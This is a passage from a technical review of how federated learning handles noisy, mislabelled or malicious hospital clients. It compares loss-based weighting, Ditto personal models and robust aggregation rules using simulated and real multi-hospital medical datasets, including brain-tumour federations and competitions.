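A large β raises the small clean client's weight but cuts the weight of the small client with rare data to nearly zero. For comparison, Scott and Zhang's formula for known flip rates would give the small clean client about 30% of the weight.

Li and colleagues write that the method reduces to standard federated learning when β is 0, but the exponential makes the weights much more equal than size weighting does. The exponential also requires β to grow with the number of clients. Suppose 100 clients are the same size, and 70 clean ones have a loss of 0.1 while 30 noisy ones have a loss of 2.3. With β at 1, a noisy client gets 98.7% of a clean client's weight. Cutting that to 1% takes a β of about 340. Li and colleagues do not report the β they used.

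The Fed-NCL experiments used 100 clients with randomly chosen dataset sizes, and about 30% of the clients had corrupted labels throughout. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 88.8% accuracy with Fed-NCL, 73.6% with the trimmed mean and 63.4% with FedAvg. Completely corrupted clients are the easiest kind to recognise by their loss, and the clean clients differed mainly in dataset size, so this test does not show what happens to clients with rare data.

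A later version of Fed-NCL weights each layer of the network separately and also corrects labels. When clients had different class mixes and about 30% of them were noisy, it reached 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% for FedAvg. Accuracy fell to 65.0% without label correction and to 51.9% without the penalty on noisy clients, so in this test down-weighting noisy clients contributed more than label correction.

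### A personal model for each client

The methods so far all produce one shared model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, instead let each client keep a personal model alongside it. Client k chooses its personal parameters v to minimise

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖²

where Fₖ is the loss on its own data and w is the shared model. The number λ controls how strongly the shared model pulls on the personal one. At zero, the client trains alone, and as λ grows, its model approaches the shared one.

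In the simplest case, each client estimates a single number, and Fₖ is half the squared distance from the client's own average. The personal estimate is then

v = (own average + λw)/(1 + λ)

so with λ at 1 it lies halfway between the two. If single observations have variance σ², true averages vary between clients with variance τ², and no client is malicious, the best λ is σ²/(nτ²) for a client with n examples. More data or greater differences between clients make the best λ smaller.

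A very small client therefore has little to personalise with. Suppose about half of patients have a condition, so σ² is about 0.25, and true rates vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. The next table compares the smallest and largest heart-disease hospitals, assuming the shared estimate equals the average rate across hospitals.

| Examples | Best λ | Weight on own data | Typical error, shared estimate | Typical error, personal estimate |
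|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 23% | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 199 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.050 | 0.029 |

Personalising cuts the large hospital's error by 42% and the small one's by 12%. The small hospital also has trouble choosing λ. If it sets aside six of its 30 patients for validation, one changed prediction moves its accuracy by 17 percentage points. In the Ditto experiments, clients with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed λ of 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise, which assumes they knew how strong the attack was.

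Malicious clients make the shared model less trustworthy, which lowers the best λ. If two of ten hospitals with 30 patients each are malicious, and their rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the best λ under Li and colleagues' formula falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Each honest hospital then puts 29% of the weight on its own data instead of 23%.

Li and colleagues measured robustness by average accuracy at honest clients, and fairness by how similar accuracy was across those clients. The following results are for handwritten characters, with malicious clients training on random labels. Brackets show the standard deviation across clients.

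| Model | No malicious clients | 50% malicious | 80% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 80.4% (11) | 72.7% (12) | 57.4% (15) |
| Trained alone | 62.8% (15) | 62.7% (14) | 60.7% (14) |
| Ditto | 83.4% (9) | 76.2% (11) | 67.2% (13) |

Across the datasets and attacks that Li and colleagues tested, Ditto's accuracy was about 6 points higher than the strongest robust method's. The comparison included Krum, Multi-Krum and rules that drop the clients with the largest updates or highest losses. Although the server was given the expected number of malicious clients, these filters either made accuracy vary more across honest clients or failed to improve average accuracy.

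Personal models also work together with robust aggregation. When 10% of clients sent greatly enlarged updates, limiting update size alone gave 79.5% accuracy, Ditto alone gave 69.5%, and the two together gave 81.3%.

Later results are less favourable. In *FedTilt*, Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025) corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images in every round.

| Images | FedAvg, clean | Ditto, clean | FedAvg, corrupted | Ditto, corrupted |
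|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Clothing | 93.7% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 74.2% | 81.7% | 52.7% |

Ditto did best on digits but far worse than FedAvg on the other corrupted datasets. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than FedAvg even with clean images. Its accuracy on corrupted clothing images also varied more between clients, with a standard deviation of 24 points compared with 4 for FedAvg.

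One possible reason is that the clients' own data were corrupted, whereas Li and colleagues evaluated only honest clients, whose data were intact. A personal model reduces the harm from other clients' errors, but it still learns from errors in its own client's data. Training may also have failed to converge. In a related test with another kind of image noise, Zhang and colleagues found that Ditto's loss was still unstable after 10,000 rounds.

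For a hospital that treats a rare disease, a personal model can retain what the shared model misses. But the personal model never leaves that hospital, so other hospitals benefit only if the server also keeps the hospital's update in the shared average.

### Computation, privacy and honesty

Keeping a doubtful client usually means giving it extra work or relying on what it reports about its own data.

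| Method | Extra work for the client | Extra information the server receives | What a dishonest client could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuor and colleagues' example filter | One pass to score examples, then less training | The loss of every example | Skip the filtering, or shift everyone's cut-off with false losses |
| FedCNI | Building prototypes and relabelling during training | The number of examples judged clean | Exaggerate that number to gain weight |
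| MaskedOptim | Learning a label for every example, if flagged | Average loss for each class | Report low losses to pass as clean |
| Fed-NCL | One pass over the data in each round | Average loss in each round | Report a very low loss to gain weight |
| Ditto | Training and storing a second model | None | Corrupt the shared model, as under FedAvg |

Discarding examples can save time overall. Tuor and colleagues measured computation time on Raspberry Pi 4 computers and simulated communication time. They found that each round was shorter after filtering because clients trained on smaller batches. They assume that clients are trustworthy and cooperative. Fed-NCL also depends heavily on clients reporting their losses honestly. If 99 equally sized clients report a loss of 0.1 and one falsely reports 0.001, the dishonest client gets about half of the total quality score. With β at 10, it then gets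 59% of the weight in the average.

Wu and colleagues warn that sending the losses of individual examples may seriously compromise privacy. Jiang and colleagues maintain that average losses by class contain no private information, but if a hospital reports a loss for a rare disease, the server can infer that the hospital has at least one such patient. If there is exactly one, the average is that patient's own loss. Ditto avoids this problem because its clients send only the updates that the shared model already requires.

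## Evidence from real hospital data

Most experiments so far divided a standard dataset among simulated clients and then corrupted some labels. Real hospitals differ in size, patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once, and nobody knows beforehand which have wrong labels. Researchers have studied real hospitals by retraining models on datasets that record where each patient was treated, and by reporting on federations that hospitals took part in.

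### Eight rules on three medical datasets

*FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail et al., 2022) provides seven healthcare datasets, each split by the institution or region the records came from. Each dataset has two to six clients, whereas most simulations use 20 to 100. Malkani used three of the datasets to compare FedAvg with seven robust rules: the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, geometric median and centred clipping.

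| Data | Clients | Training examples, largest client first | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | 199, 172, 85, 30 | Accuracy |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | 248, 164, 156, 129, 129, 40 | C-index |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | 9,930, 3,163, 2,691, 1,807, 655, 351 | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk, so random guessing scores 50%. All the trained models were linear. For the skin images, a fixed network turned each image into 1,280 numbers, and the clients trained a linear classifier on them. Malkani reproduced the published FedAvg results, chose the settings on validation data, and then did 54,214 training runs, usually with 20 random seeds per configuration.

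With so few clients, some robust aggregation rules cannot be used. Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five clients to tolerate one bad client, and Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them, needs seven. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which is the same as taking the median. Bucketing does not help either, because grouping four hospitals in pairs leaves only two buckets, and one bad hospital corrupts one of them.

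### Which hospitals lose influence

In the first test, every hospital was honest, but the server still guarded against one bad client. The results therefore show how much a defence harms performance when every client is honest.

On the heart data, the Swiss hospital, which had 30 patients, lost the most influence. With equal starting weights, its relative influence was 0.49 under the median, 0.64 under centred clipping and 0.66 under the geometric median. With starting weights based on size, it was 0.53 under the trimmed mean, 0.13 under the geometric median and zero under the median. This fits the earlier calculation, in which sampling noise pushed the smallest hospital's update furthest from the others.

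The skin data show the opposite pattern. The largest centre has 53% of the images but supplied only 8% of the combined update under the equal-weight median and 7% under the equal-weight geometric median (relative influences of 0.48 and 0.43, where 1 is an equal share of one-sixth). The smallest centre, with 2% of the images, supplied 26% to 28%. Both rules also tended to discount the larger regions in the breast cancer data.

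Malkani attributes both patterns to how far each client's update lies from the consensus. In all three datasets, clients with more distant updates tended to have less influence under the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping. Part of this correlation is automatic, since these rules return a result close to the updates they favour. Still, distance explains why a different kind of hospital loses influence in each dataset. It depends not only on sampling noise but also on how different a hospital's patients are and how far its training moves the model, and in two of the three datasets these other factors seem to have mattered more than noise.

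Krum favoured a small client most strongly. On the breast cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, the region with 40 patients, in about 73% of rounds, which is 4.4 times an equal share. Krum's C-index was 69.0%, compared with 82.0% for equal-weight FedAvg.

Multi-Krum is the clearest example of a filter rejecting an honest hospital. On the skin data, it kept five of the six updates in each round, and the one it dropped was almost always from the centre with 1,807 images. With equal weights, overall balanced accuracy fell from 49.6% under FedAvg to 48.0% under Multi-Krum, but the lowest accuracy at any centre fell from 43.8% to 36.8%. With updates weighted by size, overall accuracy fell by 2 percentage points and the lowest by 9. The centre with the lowest accuracy was not necessarily the one that Multi-Krum dropped.

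### Influence and accuracy

A hospital can have less influence without getting a worse model. The next table gives the Swiss hospital's share of the combined update on the heart data, calculated from its relative influence.

| Rule | Starting weights | Swiss hospital's share | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy at any hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Equal | 25% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Median | Equal | 12% | 72.8% | 69.8% |
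| Geometric median | Equal | 17% | 70.1% | 65.8% |
| Centred clipping | Equal | 16% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| FedAvg | Size | 6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Median | Size | 0% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Geometric median | Size | 1% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| Centred clipping | Size | 3% | 74.7% | 61.6% |

Centred clipping with equal weights reduced the Swiss hospital's share of the combined update to 16%, about a third less than under equal weighting alone, yet it gave the highest accuracy at the worst-served hospital. That 16% was still more than twice the Swiss hospital's share of the patients. A rule can therefore discount a small hospital compared with equal weighting and still give it more influence than ordinary size-weighted FedAvg does.

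The size-weighted median ignored the Swiss hospital completely and produced the lowest accuracy at any hospital, 58.8%. But the Swiss hospital did not have the lowest accuracy under either version of FedAvg. A hospital's accuracy depends on how well the shared model fits its patients, and updates from hospitals with similar patients can improve that fit as much as its own updates.

Size weighting lowered the accuracy of the worst-served hospital on the heart data, but it did not do so on every dataset. On the skin data, switching FedAvg from equal to size weights raised overall balanced accuracy from 49.6% to 54.8% and the lowest figure at any centre from 43.8% to 48.8%. On the breast cancer data, the average rose by 0.6 points and the lowest figure fell by 1.0.

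Favouring a small centre can also reduce performance at the others. When the equal-weight geometric median increased the influence of the smallest skin centre, accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but balanced accuracy across all the centres fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

### When one hospital has more than half of the data

Weighting a median by dataset size can give one hospital complete control over the result. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter and adds up their weights in that order until it reaches half of the total. If one client has more than half of the weight, the sum always reaches the halfway point at that client's value, so that value is the median. The same is true of the geometric median, because each client pulls the result toward its own value with a force equal to its weight, and a client with 53% of the weight outweighs all the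 others combined.

On the skin data, the size-weighted median used the largest centre's update as the combined update, so the other five centres had almost no influence, even though every centre was honest. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under size-weighted FedAvg. When the largest centre sent bad updates, the model did little better than guessing under most kinds of attack.

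Excluding a client can create the same problem. None of the hospitals in the heart disease data has more than half of the patients, but without the largest one, in Cleveland, the Hungarian hospital has 60% of the remaining patients. If a server excludes a large hospital and then takes a size-weighted median, the next largest may determine the result by itself.

Malkani recommends selecting or trimming updates by client count first, then weighting only the remaining updates by size. Bad updates from the largest skin centre lowered balanced accuracy by 3.0 points under a trimmed mean weighted this way, compared with 25.1 points under the size-weighted median. These figures exclude the effect of losing that centre's good data.

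### Separating lost data from bad updates

When a large hospital starts sending bad updates, the federation also loses the good updates it used to send. Malkani separated the two effects with a leave-out control, the same training run without that hospital:

total change = (result without the hospital − result with it honest) + (result with it faulty − result without it)

The first bracket is the effect of losing the hospital's data, and the second is the damage from its bad updates. Malkani measured both on the remaining hospitals. The table averages over several kinds of bad update, including flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise.

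| Rule | Starting weights | Heart, losing Cleveland | Heart, its bad updates | Skin, losing the largest centre | Skin, its bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Equal | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| FedAvg | Size | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | Equal | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median | Size | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | Equal | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
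| Centred clipping | Size | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

On the heart data, accuracy with the equal-weight median fell by almost 19 points when Cleveland sent bad updates. It fell just as far in the control, where Cleveland sent nothing, so the drop doesn't show that the median failed.

The control also shows the effect of perfect filtering, since it excludes only the faulty hospital. Under size-weighted FedAvg, excluding a faulty Cleveland would raise accuracy at the other three hospitals by 15.7 points, while excluding an honest Cleveland would lower it by only 1.9. Under the equal-weight median, excluding a faulty Cleveland would not improve accuracy, because the median already neutralises its updates.

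However, the "data loss" figures range from 1.9 to 19.1 points even though every row removes the same 199 patients, so most of the larger losses must come from how the rule combines the three remaining hospitals. Size-weighted FedAvg gives the Hungarian hospital 60% of the weight, while the equal-weight median counts all three hospitals equally, though they have 172, 85 and 30 patients.

On the heart data, the equal-weight robust rules did not help on average. Across every choice of faulty hospital, their mean accuracy was 64.1% to 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for equal-weight FedAvg. On the other two datasets, FedAvg lost about 9 points and the robust rules lost 1.5 to 5.5.

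Robust rules can also do harm when a bad update resembles honest ones. In one simulated attack, the faulty hospital shifted each parameter by one standard deviation of the honest values. On the heart data, the attack barely changed the lowest accuracy among the honest hospitals under equal-weight FedAvg, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median. With only four clients, a small change in one value can noticeably shift the median.

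### What exclusion costs a hospital's own patients

Excluding small centres had little effect on the others. When Malkani left out pairs of skin centres that did not include the largest centre, balanced accuracy at the remaining centres fell by an average of 0.8 points under equal-weight FedAvg and 1.7 points under size-weighted FedAvg.

Performance can fall far more on the excluded hospital's own patients. Malkani tested each leave-out model on the missing hospital's patients and found losses of up to 34.4 points on the heart data, 14.9 on breast cancer and 42.0 on skin lesions. These figures come closer to measuring the effect of filtering, because a filtered hospital still receives the shared model trained by the others. Malkani presents them as the effect of staying out of the federation, but a hospital that stayed out could train its own model.

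These are the largest losses across all hospitals and rules, so they do not show the typical loss. The 34.4-point loss was at the Hungarian hospital, which has 172 training patients, under the size-weighted trimmed mean. Under the same rule, there was also a 19.1-point loss at the other three hospitals when the Hungarian one was missing, so part of the 34.4-point loss probably comes from using a trimmed mean with only three clients. The breast cancer figure is for Europe, where only two patients in the test set died.

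A hospital loses nothing by being excluded if its updates already had no effect on the shared model. Under the size-weighted median and geometric median on the skin data, the five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 points when they left.

### Limits of the audit

Some hospitals have very few test patients. The Swiss hospital has 16, so an accuracy of 65% there has a standard error of about 12 points. At the Hungarian hospital, which has 89, the standard error is about 5 points. Malkani's confidence intervals are mostly below one point, but they cover variation between training runs on the same patients, not the uncertainty from having so few patients. Comparing two rules on the same patients is more reliable than either accuracy alone, but a difference of 4 points at one hospital could still depend on a few patients.

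The audit also covers only federations of four or six clients and only linear models. Linear models may conflict more between hospitals than larger networks would. The faults were simulated, so the results do not show whether robust rules would catch the mistakes hospitals really make.

### A 71-site federation with one mislabelled site

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati and colleagues (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents to train and test a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They trained a starting model on 231 public cases from 16 sites. Another 49 sites then trained it further with size-weighted FedAvg for 73 rounds, and the remaining six provided only test data.

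The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. On scans held back at the participating sites, the final model's score was 33% higher than the starting model's for the tumour core, which surgeons aim to remove, and 16% higher for the whole tumour. On scans from the six test-only sites, the score rose 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole tumour.

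More data did not always help. A preliminary model trained on 2,471 cases did about as well on scans from outside sites as the final model, which was trained on more than twice as many. Averaging the predictions of four models, each trained separately at one of the largest sites, also gave results not significantly different from the final model's. All four started from the public model, which had already been trained on data from 16 other sites.

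Before training, the organisers gave every site a written protocol with examples of common errors, software for preparing scans, and interactive training sessions. They still found wrong outlines. During training, they noticed errors serious enough to lower the overall validation score and had them corrected. They found subtler errors only after training, when they looked for sites where the final model scored badly.

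One of these was Site 48, which had 46 cases. The model's scores there were unstable and well below the federation's average, and a small sample of scans the site shared contained wrong outlines. By then the site had taken part in all of the training. Pati and colleagues suggest that the site did little harm because it was so small. Under size weighting it had about 0.8% of the total weight, which supports this explanation.

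They present the result as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data, because the overall score kept rising during training. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much better the model would have been without Site 48 or with its labels corrected. The site's low scores don't show this, because its validation scans probably had wrong outlines too, so even a perfect model would have scored badly on them.

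Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts when a model scores unusually badly at a site, so that staff there can review the failed cases. These alerts would catch faults like those at Site 48 earlier, but they would also flag hospitals with unusual patients. They mention, for example, that patients in low-income regions may have more advanced disease at diagnosis. A review of scans would not harm such a hospital, but automatic exclusion would remove its data.

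Other early federations were smaller, such as the EXAM study, which used X-rays and medical records from 20 sites to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*). Pati and colleagues point out that EXAM's labels came from entries in medical records, while their own study needed experts to outline tumours by hand. The quality of a hospital's labels can therefore vary from project to project.

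### Gains at small hospitals

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared shared models with models that each hospital trained alone. The data came from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals, and the models predicted deaths using age, sex, vital signs and blood tests. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

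The gains were largest at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients, a shared random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) had an AUC 0.37 higher than the hospital's own. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.63, because the hospital had only about 17 test patients. Averaged over all 21 hospitals, the gain was 0.05 for the random forest, 0.06 for a small neural network and almost zero for logistic regression.

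Sharing did not help every hospital. The shared random forest improved the average estimate at 16 of the 21 hospitals, but the confidence intervals for the change included zero at most hospitals. The shared neural network lowered the AUC by 0.09 at one hospital, which Wichmann and colleagues attribute to that hospital's unusual data. At the two largest hospitals, local neural networks and logistic regression models did slightly better than the shared ones.

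The random forest also shows how much a small hospital can gain from a shared model that it barely influences. Wichmann and colleagues fixed the forest at 550 trees and had each hospital build a share proportional to its number of patients, so the hospital with 86 patients would have built about three. Nearly all of its gain must have come from other hospitals' trees. A small hospital with ordinary patients would therefore lose very little by being filtered out, as long as it still received the shared model.

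That reasoning does not apply to a hospital with rare cases, since no other hospital's trees would have been trained on similar patients. Wichmann and colleagues did not test filtering or report on label errors, so their results cannot show whether any hospital's data made the shared model worse.

### Brain tumour competitions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition that grew out of the 71-site project, let teams choose which clients to use. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) analyses the 2022 results. In one task, seven teams trained a model in a simulation that used scans from 23 medical sites, with limited training time. Sites with many scans took the longest to complete each round of training.

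The top-ranked team used only the six largest sites. The second alternated between using every site and dropping the slow ones, while the fifth dropped large sites at random. Every team that used only some of the sites reported faster training with no loss of accuracy. The teams also used different weights and learning rates, so the rankings do not measure the effect of client selection alone. They chose sites for speed and size, so the results provide little evidence about removing sites with bad labels.

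The other task tested 41 finished models, all trained on pooled data, at 32 institutions. Most did well on average, but accuracy dropped at several institutions. The top-ranked model failed on some scans both at institutions that had supplied training data and at those that had not, so including a hospital's data did not guarantee good results for all its patients.

*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) describes a later round with six teams. The winning method adjusted the clients' weights using a PID controller, a standard engineering method that corrects a system based on its current error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The ranking was based on accuracy on the test cases and training speed, with no separate score for the site where the model performed worst.

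The next competition will include many more small and unusual sites. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes the design for 2027, which uses data from 26 institutions with between 4 and 542 training cases each. Nineteen have fewer than 50. One task is to distinguish glioma, a group of tumours that includes glioblastoma, from meningioma, a different type of brain tumour. Sixteen sites have only glioma cases and two have only meningioma cases.

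This will be a hard test for robust averaging. Sites with only glioma cases make up 62% of the total, so if their updates all push the classifier towards predicting glioma, a coordinate-wise median will move the same way. The two meningioma-only sites will look like outliers even if every label is right. The organisers provide the median as one of three reference methods, along with size-weighted FedAvg and a clipped average, so entrants can compare them directly. Scoring uses balanced accuracy and a similar measure, which will penalise a model that performs poorly on meningioma.

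Label quality also varies between sites. Most glioma diagnoses come from tissue samples, but those in the sub-Saharan African group come from scans alone. These patients may be both under-represented and less certainly diagnosed, so excluding their hospitals could remove some wrong labels along with the only data on that population. The challenge can measure accuracy for different hospitals and rules, but separating these two effects would require tissue diagnoses for the same patients.

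### Why working federations rarely test filtering

To find out how filtering out a suspect site would have changed the model, a federation has to train it again without that site. For the 71-site brain tumour project, that would mean bringing back dozens of hospitals for another 73 rounds of training. Leaving out each of the 49 training sites in turn would take 49 more runs, and leaving out every possible pair would take 1,176. Malkani could run tens of thousands of comparisons because the datasets were public and the models were small. Outside researchers cannot do the same for the brain tumour project because most of the hospitals' scans are not public.

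Even a second run might not show the effect of a small site. In the 71-site project, more than doubling the number of cases made no significant difference on 154 scans from outside hospitals. Removing 46 cases would probably change the average by much less. The effect on Site 48's own patients could be larger, but experts would have to redraw the outlines on its validation scans before it could be measured.

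Federations also try to fix data problems before they need to filter out any clients. In the federation described by Pati and colleagues, the organisers trained the sites and had the errors they found during training corrected, so the final model reflects data already partly cleaned by hand. This is sensible for a medical project, but it means the results don't show how an automatic filter would have treated the original data.

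Projects on rare diseases have particular reason to keep their small hospitals, because removing all of them could leave too few patients to study. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026), on anal cancer, explains that patients with rare cancers are few and spread over many institutions.

A practical test would start with a site where reviewers have found label errors. The federation could train three models: one with the site's original labels, one with corrected labels, and one without the site. The other hospitals' batches would stay the same across all three, as in Malkani's controls. Testing each model on correctly labelled patients from that site and from the others would show whether exclusion helped, whom it helped, and how much more the federation would have gained by correcting the labels.
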